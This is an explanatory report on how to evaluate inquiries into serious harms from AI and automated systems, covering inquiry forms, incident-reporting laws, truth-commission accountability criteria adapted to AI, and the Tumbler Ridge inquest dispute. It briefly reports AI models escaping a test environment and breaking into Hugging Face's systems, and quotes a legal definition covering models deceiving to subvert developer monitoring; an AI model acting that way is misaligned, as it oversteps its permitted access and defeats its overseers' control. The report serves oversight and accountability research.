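# Evaluating inquiries into serious harms from AI systems

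## What inquiries into AI harms are and what they are for

An inquiry into an AI harm is an official or independent investigation that establishes and reports how an AI or other automated system contributed to serious harm. The harm may be a single death, such as when an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It may also be an injustice to many thousands of people, as when a government computer system sends out false debt notices. Ministers, coroners, parliaments, accident investigators and regulators hold such inquiries, and companies sometimes commission them. Few inquiries into modern machine learning (software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's rules) have finished, so most of what researchers know about good and bad inquiries comes from inquiries into disasters, abuse in institutions, failures of government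 and simpler automated systems.

Evaluating an inquiry means asking how well it was conducted and what difference it made. Fame is poor evidence of either, since an inquiry is usually famous because of the harm it examines. A government may also benefit from an inquiry regardless of its quality. In *Public Inquiries and Policy Design*, Stark and Yates note that announcing an inquiry can relieve political pressure and temporarily reduce attention to an issue, and that critics see some inquiries as a way for governments to avoid radical reform.

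Length is no better a guide. The Scottish Parliament's *Cost-effectiveness of Scottish public inquiries* summarises 15 responses to a call for views in 2025. The Faculty of Advocates, the body of Scotland's courtroom lawyers, said that the inquiries into the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion and the Dunblane school shooting had short, general terms of reference (the written statement of what an inquiry must investigate) and did not run far over time or cost. Terms of reference have since grown longer. The Law Society thought it difficult to assess an inquiry unless its terms of reference set goals. The full cost of inquiries is also uncertain, because published totals leave out what public bodies spend on responding. One Scottish health body, NHS National Services Scotland, said it had spent £3.1 million on this since 2021/22. These are the views of interested parties, some of whom earn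 fees from inquiries or bear the cost of responding to them, but they largely agree that an inquiry's value is difficult to measure.

### The forms an inquiry can take

The best-known form is the public inquiry. Some countries call the most formal kind a royal commission. Stark and Yates define public inquiries as temporary working groups that governments create, mandate and make independent to find facts, hold people to account or develop lessons for policy. Their evidence-gathering is open to the public, and they rely on others to carry out their advice. Other forms differ mainly in who starts them and what powers they have. The table shows the usual arrangements, though details vary by country.

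| Form | Who starts it | Can it compel evidence? | May it assign blame? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public inquiry | A government | Yes, if set up under a statute with such powers; otherwise it relies on cooperation | It may criticise, but cannot find civil or criminal liability | A public report with findings and recommendations |
| Inquest | A coroner, after certain kinds of death | Usually | No | A conclusion on who died and how, sometimes with recommendations |
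| Safety investigation | A standing accident-investigation body | Usually | No; it looks for causes | A report on causes, with safety recommendations |
| Parliamentary inquiry | A legislature or one of its committees | Often | Politically, yes; legally, no | Hearings and a report, sometimes draft laws |
| Regulatory probe | A regulator, on its own initiative or after a complaint | Yes, within the laws it enforces | Yes; it may find a breach of the law | A decision, fine, order or settlement, often without a full public account |
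| Company-commissioned review | The company | No | Only within the scope the company sets | A report to the company, which usually decides what to publish |

The same event can lead to several forms of inquiry. After the Arizona crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board, a standing accident investigator, looked for causes, and prosecutors separately charged the safety driver. Keeping these jobs apart is useful because engineers and operators are likely to speak more freely to an investigator who is not trying to establish their guilt. But a good safety investigation may leave a bereaved family not knowing who was responsible.

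British public inquiries set up under statute often leave their powers to compel evidence unused, because the existence of those powers is often enough to make reluctant witnesses cooperate, according to Ireton (2025), in *Forensic, Policy, and Truth-Telling Inquiries and UK Public Inquiry Reform*. A review commissioned by a company has no comparable power. This weakness became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, responded by asking that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause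 investigations* reports. Companies can agree to these requests or refuse them.

Regulators are better placed in this respect. An amendment to the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and strengthened the European AI Office, which supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists powers to open investigations, compel information, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. However, a regulator uses such powers to decide whether a company broke a particular law, and a harm can be serious even if no law was broken.

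Legislatures set their own questions, which makes parliamentary inquiries flexible but also partisan. After winning both houses of the US Congress in November 2026, Democrats promised a wide range of investigations into technology companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Whether a real inquiry follows will depend on how Congress settles such disputes.

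### Three purposes

All public inquiries establish facts, analyse them and write a report, but their purposes differ. Ireton, a specialist in inquiry law at Nottingham Law School, sorts them into three types by primary purpose.

A forensic inquiry reconstructs particular events in detail. It exposes wrongdoing and failure, gives a view on who was culpable and recommends ways to prevent a repeat. One example is the Bloody Sunday Inquiry, into the shooting of civilians by British soldiers in Northern Ireland in 1972. Such an inquiry needs time and suits a judge or senior lawyer as chair.

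A policy inquiry is mainly forward-looking. It studies broad failures of administration and regulation, and relies more on expert reports, statistics and public submissions than on close questioning of witnesses. Ireton classes the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry as a policy inquiry. Subject experts may be better than judges at chairing these inquiries, and the people harmed may get fewer chances to speak.

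Truth-telling inquiries aim to hear the people affected, acknowledge what happened to them and correct the historical record. Ireton's example is the inquiry into Ireland's mother and baby homes, institutions that housed unmarried mothers and their children. She notes that many forensic and policy inquiries now run a forum for personal testimony alongside their formal hearings.

An evaluator who ignores these differences will fault inquiries for not doing things they were never meant to do. An excellent policy inquiry into chatbots and teenagers' mental health might not settle how any one child died, and an excellent forensic inquiry into a single crash might offer little on transport policy. Ireton argues that wanting one inquiry to do everything causes much of the delay and expense that people complain about. She also points out that no public inquiry can award compensation or find anyone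 legally liable, so ministers who promise that an inquiry will "deliver justice" raise expectations it cannot meet.

Some see a larger role for inquiries, including a House of Lords committee that Ireton is partly arguing against. In 2024 it described them as a way to identify those responsible and give victims catharsis. Judging an inquiry only by its stated purpose is also a problem because the government usually chooses that purpose and may itself be at fault. A minister who fears blame can order a forward-looking policy inquiry, which may then meet its terms perfectly without examining who ignored the warnings. It is sensible to ask first whether the purpose suited the harm, and only then whether the inquiry fulfilled it. Mass injustices by automated systems are hard cases because the people affected often want the facts of their own case, an acknowledgement and a change in the rules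 all at once.

### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ on whether harm must actually occur. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, does not. Legal definitions are narrower, and they determine which events a company must report to an authority.

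Under the EU AI Act a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report such incidents from 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because the July amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems themselves. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. In draft guidance on Article 73, the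 European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Article 55 duty already applies, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones. Its term is "critical safety incident", which again has four branches:

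- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk coming to pass;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

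Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. No federal statute yet overrides these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would limit new state rules on incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors now proposes to let stronger state laws stand.

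Whether an AI incident must be reported can depend on how the law is worded, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the break-in may fall outside the state laws. Nobody was hurt, which rules out three of the four ways an incident can qualify, and it is doubtful that the event demonstrated enough catastrophic risk to meet the fourth. However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats the same event as reportable in Europe, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office.

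Reporting an incident falls far short of holding an inquiry. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the California reports through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions that legislators see. Anonymised yearly summaries are due to begin in 2027. The definitions also exclude much that deserves investigation. For example, SB 53 would not cover a benefits agency that used a simple program to demand money from people who owed nothing.

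### Precedents from outside machine learning

That last example is close to Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and treated mismatches with what they had reported as debts. Horizon, the accounting software in British Post Office branches, showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted people who ran the branches. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic and Horizon was faulty conventional software, so neither system used machine learning.

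These cases still count as precedents because much of the harm came from the institutions around the software. Officials and managers trusted the output, the people accused had to disprove it, and the organisation that held the records had reasons to defend the system. All of that can recur with a learned model. The cases are weaker as technical precedents, because an investigator can trace a wrong debt to the averaging rule, or a false shortfall to a bug, whereas a learned model may contain no faulty line of code to find. Investigators may have to run the model many times and study its training data, and METR has asked for the access needed to do this.

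Truth commissions are the other main source of guidance, though they are further from computing. A truth commission is a temporary body, with official authority, that investigates a pattern of past abuses, engages directly with the people affected and publishes a report. The most famous is South Africa's, which began hearings in 1996, after the end of apartheid. Truth-telling in Ireton's sense is a purpose that other kinds of inquiry can share. Scholars have spent decades asking whether truth commissions work, and they study problems that can also arise in inquiries into AI harms: large numbers of victims, facts that powerful institutions dispute, and recommendations that a commission cannot enforce.

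The comparison with truth commissions has limits. They mostly deal with political violence, much of it deliberate, and often follow a war or a change of regime. Harm from an AI system is often unintended. The company responsible may be foreign and still in business, and may have altered or withdrawn the system before anyone can examine it. Some AI harms are also single events with no pattern behind them, and an inquest or a safety investigation is a closer model for these.

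### From set-up to impact

Inquiries of all forms go through roughly the same stages. Somebody sets up the inquiry and decides its powers and terms of reference. The inquiry gathers evidence and, usually over the same period, engages with the people harmed and the wider public. It then writes a report containing findings, which are its conclusions on fact or responsibility, and recommendations. Others may then act on the report, though their actions may not make anyone safer or better off. Fourteen criteria, drawn mainly from research on truth commissions, break these stages down further.

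Evaluators divide an inquiry's results into outputs, outcomes and impact. Outputs are what the inquiry itself produces, such as hearings and a report. Outcomes are what others then do, such as passing laws or paying compensation. Impact is the difference those actions make to people's lives. A respondent to the Scottish Parliament cited the inquiry into the 1971 Ibrox disaster, in which 66 people died in a crush at a Glasgow football ground, as one that worked, because its recommendations led to a safety law in 1975. That law was an impressive outcome, but the record on impact is weaker. A fire killed 56 people at Bradford City's ground in 1985, and the crush at Hillsborough in Sheffield in 1989 led to 97 deaths.

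The most common measure of outcomes is the implementation rate, the share of recommendations that the responsible bodies have carried out, not merely accepted. It is useful but incomplete. Stark and Yates point out that an inquiry can influence policy even when governments ignore its recommendations, by shaping public debate and giving campaigners an authoritative source to cite. They also suggest that an inquiry's effect may depend on who controls it. Inquiries that have transformed policy tended to control their own work, while those controlled by a government are more likely to produce minor adjustments. The set-up stage therefore affects everything after it, although independence also has a drawback, since a government can set aside a report it dislikes.

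This kind of indirect influence is hard to prove because doing so requires estimating what would have happened without the inquiry. The estimate is especially difficult for AI systems because companies can change their products so quickly. Uber suspended its self-driving tests on public roads almost immediately after the Arizona crash. The National Transportation Safety Board did not publish its final report until late the following year, so the report cannot have caused the suspension.

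## Criteria from truth commissions and how far they carry over

An inquiry's final effects are hard to separate from those of other events, so it helps to examine the steps by which the inquiry should produce them. *Truth Commissions and the Accountability Relationships They Generate* (Fernández Torné, 2015) takes this approach to truth commissions and sets out fourteen criteria for judging them. The idea came from Nepal, where Fernández Torné watched victims' groups, members of parliament and the government negotiate over a truth commission that did not yet exist (*How Truth Commissions Promote Accountability*, his 2017 thesis). He came to think that a commission has its effect largely through the relationships it creates, in which some people have to answer to others. His criteria therefore test only for accountability, not for other things people want from inquiries, such as healing or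 safer products.

### Answerability and enforcement

In this framework, accountability consists of answerability and enforcement. Answerability means that officials must say what they decided and explain why. Enforcement means the consequences that follow. Some scholars count only punishment as enforcement, but Fernández Torné sides with those who also include compensation and other remedies.

Answerability and enforcement can each exist without the other. The political scientist Andreas Schedler, who drew the distinction, gives elections as an example of enforcement alone, since voters can punish a politician who never explained anything. The truth commissions in Chile and South Africa mainly produced answerability, with public exposure as the only penalty. Companies can also face one without the other, as when a firm pays a settlement and admits nothing, or when a chief executive answers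 questions at a hearing and is not penalized.

Accountability can also be horizontal or vertical. It is horizontal when one state body has the legal power to check another and is willing to use it, as when a commission questions the police. It is vertical when citizens and their organisations hold the state to account. They can do this through elections, or through lobbying and bad publicity if the state has to respond.

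Fernández Torné divides the life of a commission into three stages. Before it exists, civil society presses the government to create one on acceptable terms, which is vertical accountability and produces answerability. While the commission is working, it questions state agencies, which is horizontal accountability and also produces answerability. The commission ceases to exist once it has reported. The government should then make its agencies carry out the recommendations, and if it does nothing, civil society has to press it to act. Both of these relationships can produce enforcement. Even a refusal can produce answerability, for example when an attorney general gives reasons for not prosecuting, but a refusal without reasons produces no accountability.

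### The fourteen criteria

Two criteria cover the period before a commission starts work:

1. Pressure from civil society was decisive in getting the commission set up. In Chile, human rights had been central to the election campaign, and the Rettig Commission began in April 1990, a month after the new president took office.
2. Such pressure changed the commission's mandate, powers or membership. In South Africa, non-governmental organisations drafted a procedure for selecting commissioners, and the authorities accepted it with minor changes.

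Seven more cover the commission's work and its report:

3. Victims, witnesses and civil society organisations had access to the commission. El Salvador's received more than 22,000 complaints, about 7,000 of them from people who came to its offices.
4. The commission had access to the main state and non-state actors, and they answered to it. El Salvador's commission had the right to enter any office in search of documents, but found few.
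5. The government made the final report public. Most governments have done so, but those of Uganda, Nepal, Haiti and Nigeria did not.
6. The report disclosed new facts and evidence. Argentina's commission documented around 9,000 disappearances and compiled information on torture centres.
7. Where people had disappeared, the commission identified burial sites. Peru's registered 4,644.
8. The report acknowledged that state agencies or non-state actors committed the violations. Guatemala's commission attributed 93% of them to the state and 3% to guerrillas, and could not identify who was responsible for the rest.
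9. The report named individual perpetrators. El Salvador's named army officers, insurgents and officials who had failed to investigate.

The last five concern what others do with the recommendations:

10. The government carried out reparation programmes. Governments in Peru and Sierra Leone, among others, did so after civil society pressed them.
11. Where people had disappeared, the authorities exhumed bodies. Peru was still doing this in 2015, twelve years after its commission reported.
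12. Prosecutions took place. South Africa's commission gave prosecutors a list of 300 cases with the names of perpetrators, but a history published in 2011 found that they had prosecuted nobody on it.
13. Perpetrators lost their public posts. Commissions in Chad, El Salvador, East Timor and Liberia recommended this, and only El Salvador's government partly complied.
14. The state adopted legal or institutional reforms to prevent a repeat. Chile changed its criminal procedure to protect due process and the right to a defence.

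Fernández Torné suggests that evaluators can apply the last five criteria after one year, five years and ten years. He sets no separate target for each date, but his cases show why it helps to repeat the check. Some measures, such as the exhumations in Peru, take a long time, and others are later reversed. In Sri Lanka, three commissions set up in 1994 to investigate disappearances recommended suspending officers who faced criminal charges. The police suspended them, but a later police circular reinstated those on bail. A court then quashed the circular after a leader of the relatives' organisation took legal action. An evaluator could have marked this criterion as met, failed or met again, depending on the date of the check.

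The Sri Lankan commissions, along with two in Nepal, are also the framework's main test so far. Fernández Torné found that all five produced a good deal of answerability but little enforcement. The Sri Lankan commissions established about 16,500 cases of disappearance or forcible removal, and prosecutors brought proceedings against 597 members of the security forces. By 2004 the courts had convicted 12, most of them junior officers. He attributes much of this to weak pressure from victims' groups and human rights campaigners. The victims' groups needed to confront the same politicians who had founded them while in opposition, and the campaigners had helped to elect the president. In a separate article on the Sri Lankan cases, he adds that a commission's long-term effect may depend on senior officials as well as political leaders.

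The finding about victims' groups is relevant to AI harms because campaigners who rely on a developer for funding or model access might find it just as awkward to press for enforcement. An evaluator should therefore check whether organisations that speak for the public took part and who funds them.

### How a report leads to change

The criteria are more useful for identifying results than for explaining how a report produces them. In *Truth commission impact*, the political scientist Onur Bakiner (2014) distinguishes several routes by which commissions have an effect. Political impact is direct when a government carries out a commission's recommendations, and indirect when civil society mobilises and forces the government to act. He treats the removal of perpetrators from office as a separate route. Judicial impact can be positive, if the commission's findings help to hold people to account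 in court, or negative, if an amnesty connected with the commission lets them escape. He concludes that commissions bring about modest political and judicial change, especially when human rights and victims' groups press for it. In an earlier version of the study, Bakiner (2011) examined ten routes and found strong evidence only for direct and indirect political impact.

Fernández Torné argues that all these routes reduce to those two, because in the first years after a dictatorship or a war, perpetrators lose their posts or stand trial only if the government allows it. This is persuasive for countries in transition, where the accused may still be powerful and the courts weak. It is less persuasive for most AI harms investigated in established democracies, where people who have lost money or a relative can sue a company or an agency without the government's consent. An inquiry's report may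 also show them which documents to ask for. It therefore makes sense to keep the judicial route separate for AI harms.

An inquiry into AI harms can also have an effect by a route that Bakiner had no reason to include. Before any government or court acts, the inquiry can lead a developer to change its product, customers to stop using it, or the developer's insurers to raise their prices. An evaluator who looked only for new laws would miss these effects.

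Bakiner's later work helps explain why some reports have more direct effect than others. According to Fernández Torné's summary, a commission that the government designs alone tends to write a report closer to what the government expected, which makes direct impact possible, although the government may still ignore it. A commission that lets civil society shape its goals and methods tends to write a more critical report, which the government may resist but the groups that took part are more likely to campaign for. According to the publisher's summary of Bakiner's book *Truth Commissions*, even commissions that achieve little can prompt victims to organise and civil society to monitor a country's human rights. A low implementation rate after one year may therefore understate what a participatory inquiry will eventually achieve.

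### What counts as success

Evaluators of truth commissions have often disagreed because they measured different things. In *Uncovering the Truth* (2007), Eric Brahm (later Wiebelhaus-Brahm) separates a commission's success from its impact. A commission succeeds if it fulfils its mandate and issues a public report, whatever changes afterwards. Even that is an achievement, since commissions in Bolivia and the Philippines closed early for lack of money or cooperation.

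Brahm thought that researchers knew very little about the impact of truth commissions. More than two dozen countries had held them by early 2006, yet most studies drew on a few famous and well-regarded ones, above all South Africa's. Former commissioners and staff wrote much of the literature. Studies relied on anecdote and moral conviction and usually stopped at the initial reception of a commission's report, partly because human rights specialists tend to move on to the next crisis. Researchers shared no criteria for success and did not agree on whether to expect good or bad effects. Statistical studies have since covered many more countries, with contradictory results.

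Research on AI harms could easily go the same way. Many of the lessons already come from a few well-documented scandals, such as Robodebt and Horizon, which may be unusual in having had determined victims and a clear fault to expose. Inquiries that closed early or attracted no attention would be just as informative, but they are harder to find.

Brahm also complains that nobody can say how much of the truth a commission uncovered without knowing how many abuses there were. This problem may be easier to deal with for some AI systems. An agency that issues debt notices by computer should have a record of each one, so an inquiry can compare the cases it traced with the total. With a chatbot, an inquiry may have logs of the conversations but will not be able to tell from them which users later came to harm.

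Agreed criteria would not end disputes over whether an inquiry succeeded, because somebody has to choose the criteria. *Transitional Justice and Theories of Change* (Gready and Robins, 2020) treats this as the central problem of evaluation, since the choice depends on who holds power. It gives the example of studies of South Africa's commission that reached very different conclusions. One followed 153 victims and found that approval of the amnesty process fell from 57.5% in 2002–03 to 20.4% in 2008. Another used surveys of the general public and concluded that the commission seemed to have brought racial groups closer together, though ongoing political change might also explain this. Both findings can be right, because the studies covered different people and different goals.

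Gready and Robins want evaluators to start from the changes that the people affected are seeking. They would also rather ask how far a commission contributed to a change, alongside other causes, than attribute the change to the commission alone. Two methods suit this approach. In outcome mapping, victims or community members say beforehand what outcomes they want, then report any changes during and after the process. In the Most Significant Change technique, participants tell stories about how an intervention changed people's lives, then choose the most important stories and discuss them.

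These methods can reveal effects that are missing from any official checklist, such as a family's restored reputation. They are weaker as evidence of cause, because people may know that their lives have improved but not why, and the most significant stories are unlikely to be typical. Gready and Robins accept that participants may have different goals. AI adds a further difficulty, because people can take part in an evaluation only if they know that a system affected them.

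In an earlier article, Gready and Robins described trials and truth commissions as events rather than processes, and said that they fail to engage with victims over time and on the victims' own terms. Fernández Torné disagrees, pointing out that the negotiations before a commission and the campaign to implement its report can each last for years, and that the public can take part in both. This answers the objection about time but not the one about victims' own terms, because an inquiry can take a decade from the first demand to the last reform and still give the people harmed no say in its questions. His first three criteria, which deal with participation, cover whether people influenced the commission's set-up and had access to it, but not whether they felt it had listened to them, so an evaluator would have to ask.

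### The criteria adapted to AI harms

The right-hand column of the table adapts the fourteen criteria to inquiries into AI harms. These adaptations are this report's own proposals and are not part of Fernández Torné's work, which deals with political violence.

| No. | For a truth commission | For an inquiry into an AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public pressure led to the commission | Public pressure, or a standing legal duty to investigate, led to the inquiry |
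| 2 | Public pressure changed its mandate, powers or membership | The people harmed influenced its terms of reference, powers or membership |
| 3 | Victims, witnesses and civil society had access | They had access, as did staff, users and outside researchers |
| 4 | State and non-state actors answered to it | The agency, developer and suppliers explained their decisions, handed over records and let investigators examine the system |
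| 5 | The government published the report | The report is public, and gives reasons for any passages left out |
| 6 | The report disclosed new facts | The report disclosed new facts about what the system did and who knew |
| 7 | The commission identified burial sites | The inquiry worked out whom the system affected |
| 8 | The report acknowledged institutional responsibility | The report set out the responsibility of each organisation, including the developer, the user of the system and the regulator |
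| 9 | The report named perpetrators | The report named responsible individuals where the evidence allowed |
| 10 | The government carried out reparations | Those responsible paid compensation and reversed wrong decisions |
| 11 | The authorities exhumed bodies | Those responsible told everyone affected and reviewed their cases |
| 12 | Prosecutions took place | Prosecutions, regulatory penalties or civil judgments followed where the evidence justified them |
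| 13 | Perpetrators lost their posts | Responsible people lost their posts; separately, the operator withdrew, restricted or repaired the system |
| 14 | The state adopted reforms | Governments and companies changed the laws, purchasing rules, testing or designs that had allowed the harm |

Most of the criteria need only new wording. The ones about burial sites and exhumation don't apply literally, but their purpose carries over. A commission on disappearances must find every victim, including those whose families never came forward. An inquiry into an automated system must do the same, and many of the people it needs to find may not know that anything happened to them. People affected by Robodebt received a demand for money, but someone whose job application was wrongly rejected by a ranking system might receive an ordinary refusal and never suspect a machine error.

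The original pair of criteria also separates what a commission does itself, locating the graves, from what the authorities do later, opening them. That division is worth keeping. The inquiry can use an agency's records to work out whom the system affected, but the agency has to contact those people and correct their cases, and it could neglect to do so even if the inquiry did its part well. For some harms, such as false information that spreads through a whole population, nobody can list the individuals affected, only estimate how many there are.

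Withdrawing a system corresponds to removing a perpetrator from office, because both stop the source of harm. The table records the two separately because they can differ greatly in what they mean for accountability. A manager who ignored warnings may keep their job after the system is withdrawn, or a company may withdraw the system to protect the manager. Withdrawal is also not always the right response. A medical system that has caused one death may have prevented others, in which case repairing or restricting it could be better.

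Some of the original criteria would produce unfair results without changes. Under the first, an investigation that opens automatically, as after an air accident, would score worse than an inquiry that bereaved families had to campaign for. In most countries families would surely prefer the automatic one, so a standing legal duty to investigate should also count. Prosecution is also a doubtful test. Truth commissions investigate killings and torture, which are crimes almost everywhere, but an AI system can do serious harm without anyone breaking the criminal law. An evaluator should mark this criterion as not applicable in such cases and for safety investigations.

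The timing of the checks also needs adjusting. Checks after one, five and ten years suit compensation schemes and legislation, but a developer may replace a model within months, so the check on whether the system is still in use should begin as soon as the report is published. It should also cover successor models, since a company can withdraw one version and sell another with the same fault.

### Weak points

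Fernández Torné does not weight the fourteen criteria, and simply adding them up could mislead people. Nine concern answerability, so a commission that met only those would score 64%, even if nobody had received compensation and no law had changed. The commissions in Sri Lanka came fairly close to this pattern. A yes-or-no mark also hides differences of degree. Relatives in Sri Lanka did receive compensation, but the amounts were very small. A scorecard should therefore show answerability and enforcement separately and give the evidence for each mark.

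A harder problem is that the framework was built for states. Two of the criteria mention non-state actors, but the examples are guerrilla groups. Horizontal accountability is between state bodies, and vertical accountability is between citizens and the state. A private developer's accountability fits neither description. Voters cannot remove its directors, and it has no general duty to explain its decisions to the public. It answers to regulators, courts, investors and customers, who may want different things.

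Evaluators could adapt the framework by applying the answerability criteria twice, once to the public body that used or permitted the system and once to the company that made it. A ministry might disclose all its emails while its supplier refuses to discuss how it tested the software. A single mark for "access to the main actors" would hide that refusal, which the ministry might even use as an excuse. Where a company sells directly to the public, the public body to examine is the regulator, if there is one.

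The criteria also don't test whether reforms make anyone safer, which is the result that matters most to many people. An evaluator can mark the last criterion as met once a government has adopted reforms. Nor do the criteria test whether the inquiry identified the right cause. A report could disclose many new facts but blame the wrong component, leading to a reform that leaves the real fault in place.

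Finally, a satisfied criterion does not show that the inquiry caused the result. The commissions in Sri Lanka recommended that arresting officers give a receipt to the detained person's family or friends. The government adopted this rule, but it had already appeared in presidential directions to the armed forces before the commissions submitted their final reports. Fernández Torné still counts it as limited enforcement because the directions might have anticipated the recommendation. That is possible, but it cannot be determined from the dates alone. Uber's suspension of its road tests long before the official crash report raises a similar doubt. Such cases are likely to be common with AI, since a company under scrutiny has strong reason to act before an inquiry reports.

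Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by recording when each result happened, whether it was already planned, and whether the people who made the decision had seen the inquiry's evidence or mentioned it at the time. They can also look at a similar company or agency that faced no inquiry. If it made the same change at about the same time, the inquiry probably contributed little to that change.

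## Mandate, independence and timing

Someone outside an inquiry usually sets its scope and powers before it hears its first witness. In the UK, ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry, what it should investigate, who chairs it and what powers it has, according to *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The government also pays for the inquiry, and one of its own departments may be among the bodies at fault.

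For each decision there is a question that an evaluator can ask, and usually a document that helps to answer it.

| Decision | Question for the evaluator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the inquiry | Could anyone other than the bodies under suspicion have started it? | The relevant statute; earlier requests for an inquiry and the reasons for refusing them |
| Who writes the terms of reference | Do they cover every organisation that could have prevented the harm, including the one that wrote them? | Drafts, consultation responses, topics that people asked for and did not get |
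| Who chairs it | Is the chair free of ties to those under investigation, and does anyone on the team understand the technology? | Declarations of interest, past employers and clients, appointments of technical advisers |
| Who pays | Can the funder shorten or stop the work by withholding money? | The budget agreement, requests for more money and the replies |
| What powers it has | Can it compel evidence from the developer, even one based abroad? | The statute, summonses, refusals, the time that disclosure took |

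### The dispute over Tumbler Ridge

A mass shooting in Canada shows how much these choices can matter. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June because of worrying conversations, but had not told the police. CityNews' *Eby says OpenAI's Altman will apologize to Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) reports that she got around the ban with a second account and that the company contacted the police only after her name became public.

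On 3 March British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced an inquest with a jury of five to seven people. Global News' *Inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting will go ahead, B.C. chief coroner says* reports that federal Conservative politicians were already asking for an independent investigation. The provincial Conservatives, then in opposition, wanted a full public inquiry and argued that it would bring out more information. Baidwan replied that the inquest could be as broad as necessary and go back years before the shooting, and that it would make a separate inquiry unnecessary. Western Standard's *BC chief coroner announces independent inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that he promised all evidence at the inquest would be open to the public, but would not say whether this would include the ChatGPT transcripts.

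The dispute resumed in October, when US prosecutors charged a man from Washington State with conspiring with Van Rootselaar in the murders. The provincial Conservative leader, Lorne Doerkson, and the local member of the legislature, Larry Neufeld, called for an inquiry under British Columbia's Public Inquiry Act. Their main reason, quoted in Juno News' *BC Conservatives join federal Tories in demanding Tumbler Ridge inquiry*, was that such an inquiry could compel witnesses, documents and evidence. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026) reports that David Eby, the premier at the time, instead pointed to the continuing police investigation and asked the federal government to make technology companies report threats of violence.

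Coroners can usually compel witnesses too, which weakens the Conservatives' point about compulsion. Their better argument is that an inquest is limited in what it can conclude. A jury can establish how eight people died and recommend changes, but it cannot find fault. Its recommendations can also be mild. In November 2026 another British Columbia jury spent nine days on the death of a 15-year-old boy from a gunshot wound, a case that did not involve AI. Its first recommendation, recorded in the BC Coroners Service's *Verdict at Coroner's Inquest* (2026), was that two ministries and a health authority "consider reviewing" how people could find crisis and safety information more easily in an emergency. Tumbler Ridge raises questions about a chatbot company's rules, gun control, policing and mental health care, so an inquest into it would need much longer than nine days.

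The best argument for the inquest is that it didn't depend on a politician. Baidwan announced it three weeks after the shooting, whereas a public inquiry needed the premier's agreement. An inquest also doesn't rule out a later inquiry, although it can make one easier to refuse. In Manitoba, police shot dead Eishia Hudson, a 16-year-old First Nations girl, in 2020. Her family still wanted a public inquiry after an inquest that ran from February to October 2026. They want it to cover other police-related deaths of Indigenous people and how the province investigates them. Manitoba's premier called the inquest a "very robust process". Hudson's father complained that the governing party had joined the family's protests while in opposition but had been absent since taking office, according to CityNews' *Winnipeg family seeks public inquiry after inquest into fatal police shooting* (2026).

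British Columbia's Conservatives now face the same test. They won the provincial election, and Doerkson became premier on 20 November with Neufeld in the cabinet (Fraser Valley News Network, *B.C.'s New Conservative Premier Lorne Doerkson Sworn In*, 2026). The two men who signed the October statement can now help bring about the inquiry they demanded. As of early December, there was no report that the government had ordered an inquiry or ruled one out, and the inquest still had no date. The American prosecution is one respectable reason to wait, but the new government has moved quickly on other matters. It told the finance minister to appoint an independent panel "immediately" to review the province's finances and publish the findings (Jäger, *BC cabinet ministers given lengthy to-do lists for next four years*, 2026).

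### Who sets the questions

If the government does order an inquiry, it will have a stake in the findings. British Columbia is suing OpenAI. In July, while preparing the case, then attorney general Niki Sharma said one aim was to pay for rebuilding in the community, including a new school. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* reports that when reporters asked her about earlier police contact with the shooter's family over mental health and guns, she referred them to the police investigation and the inquest. The province stands to gain money if OpenAI was at fault, and its own services may be part of the explanation for the shooting. Neufeld said in March that the "root cause" was the failure of the mental health system, which his opponents were running at the time.

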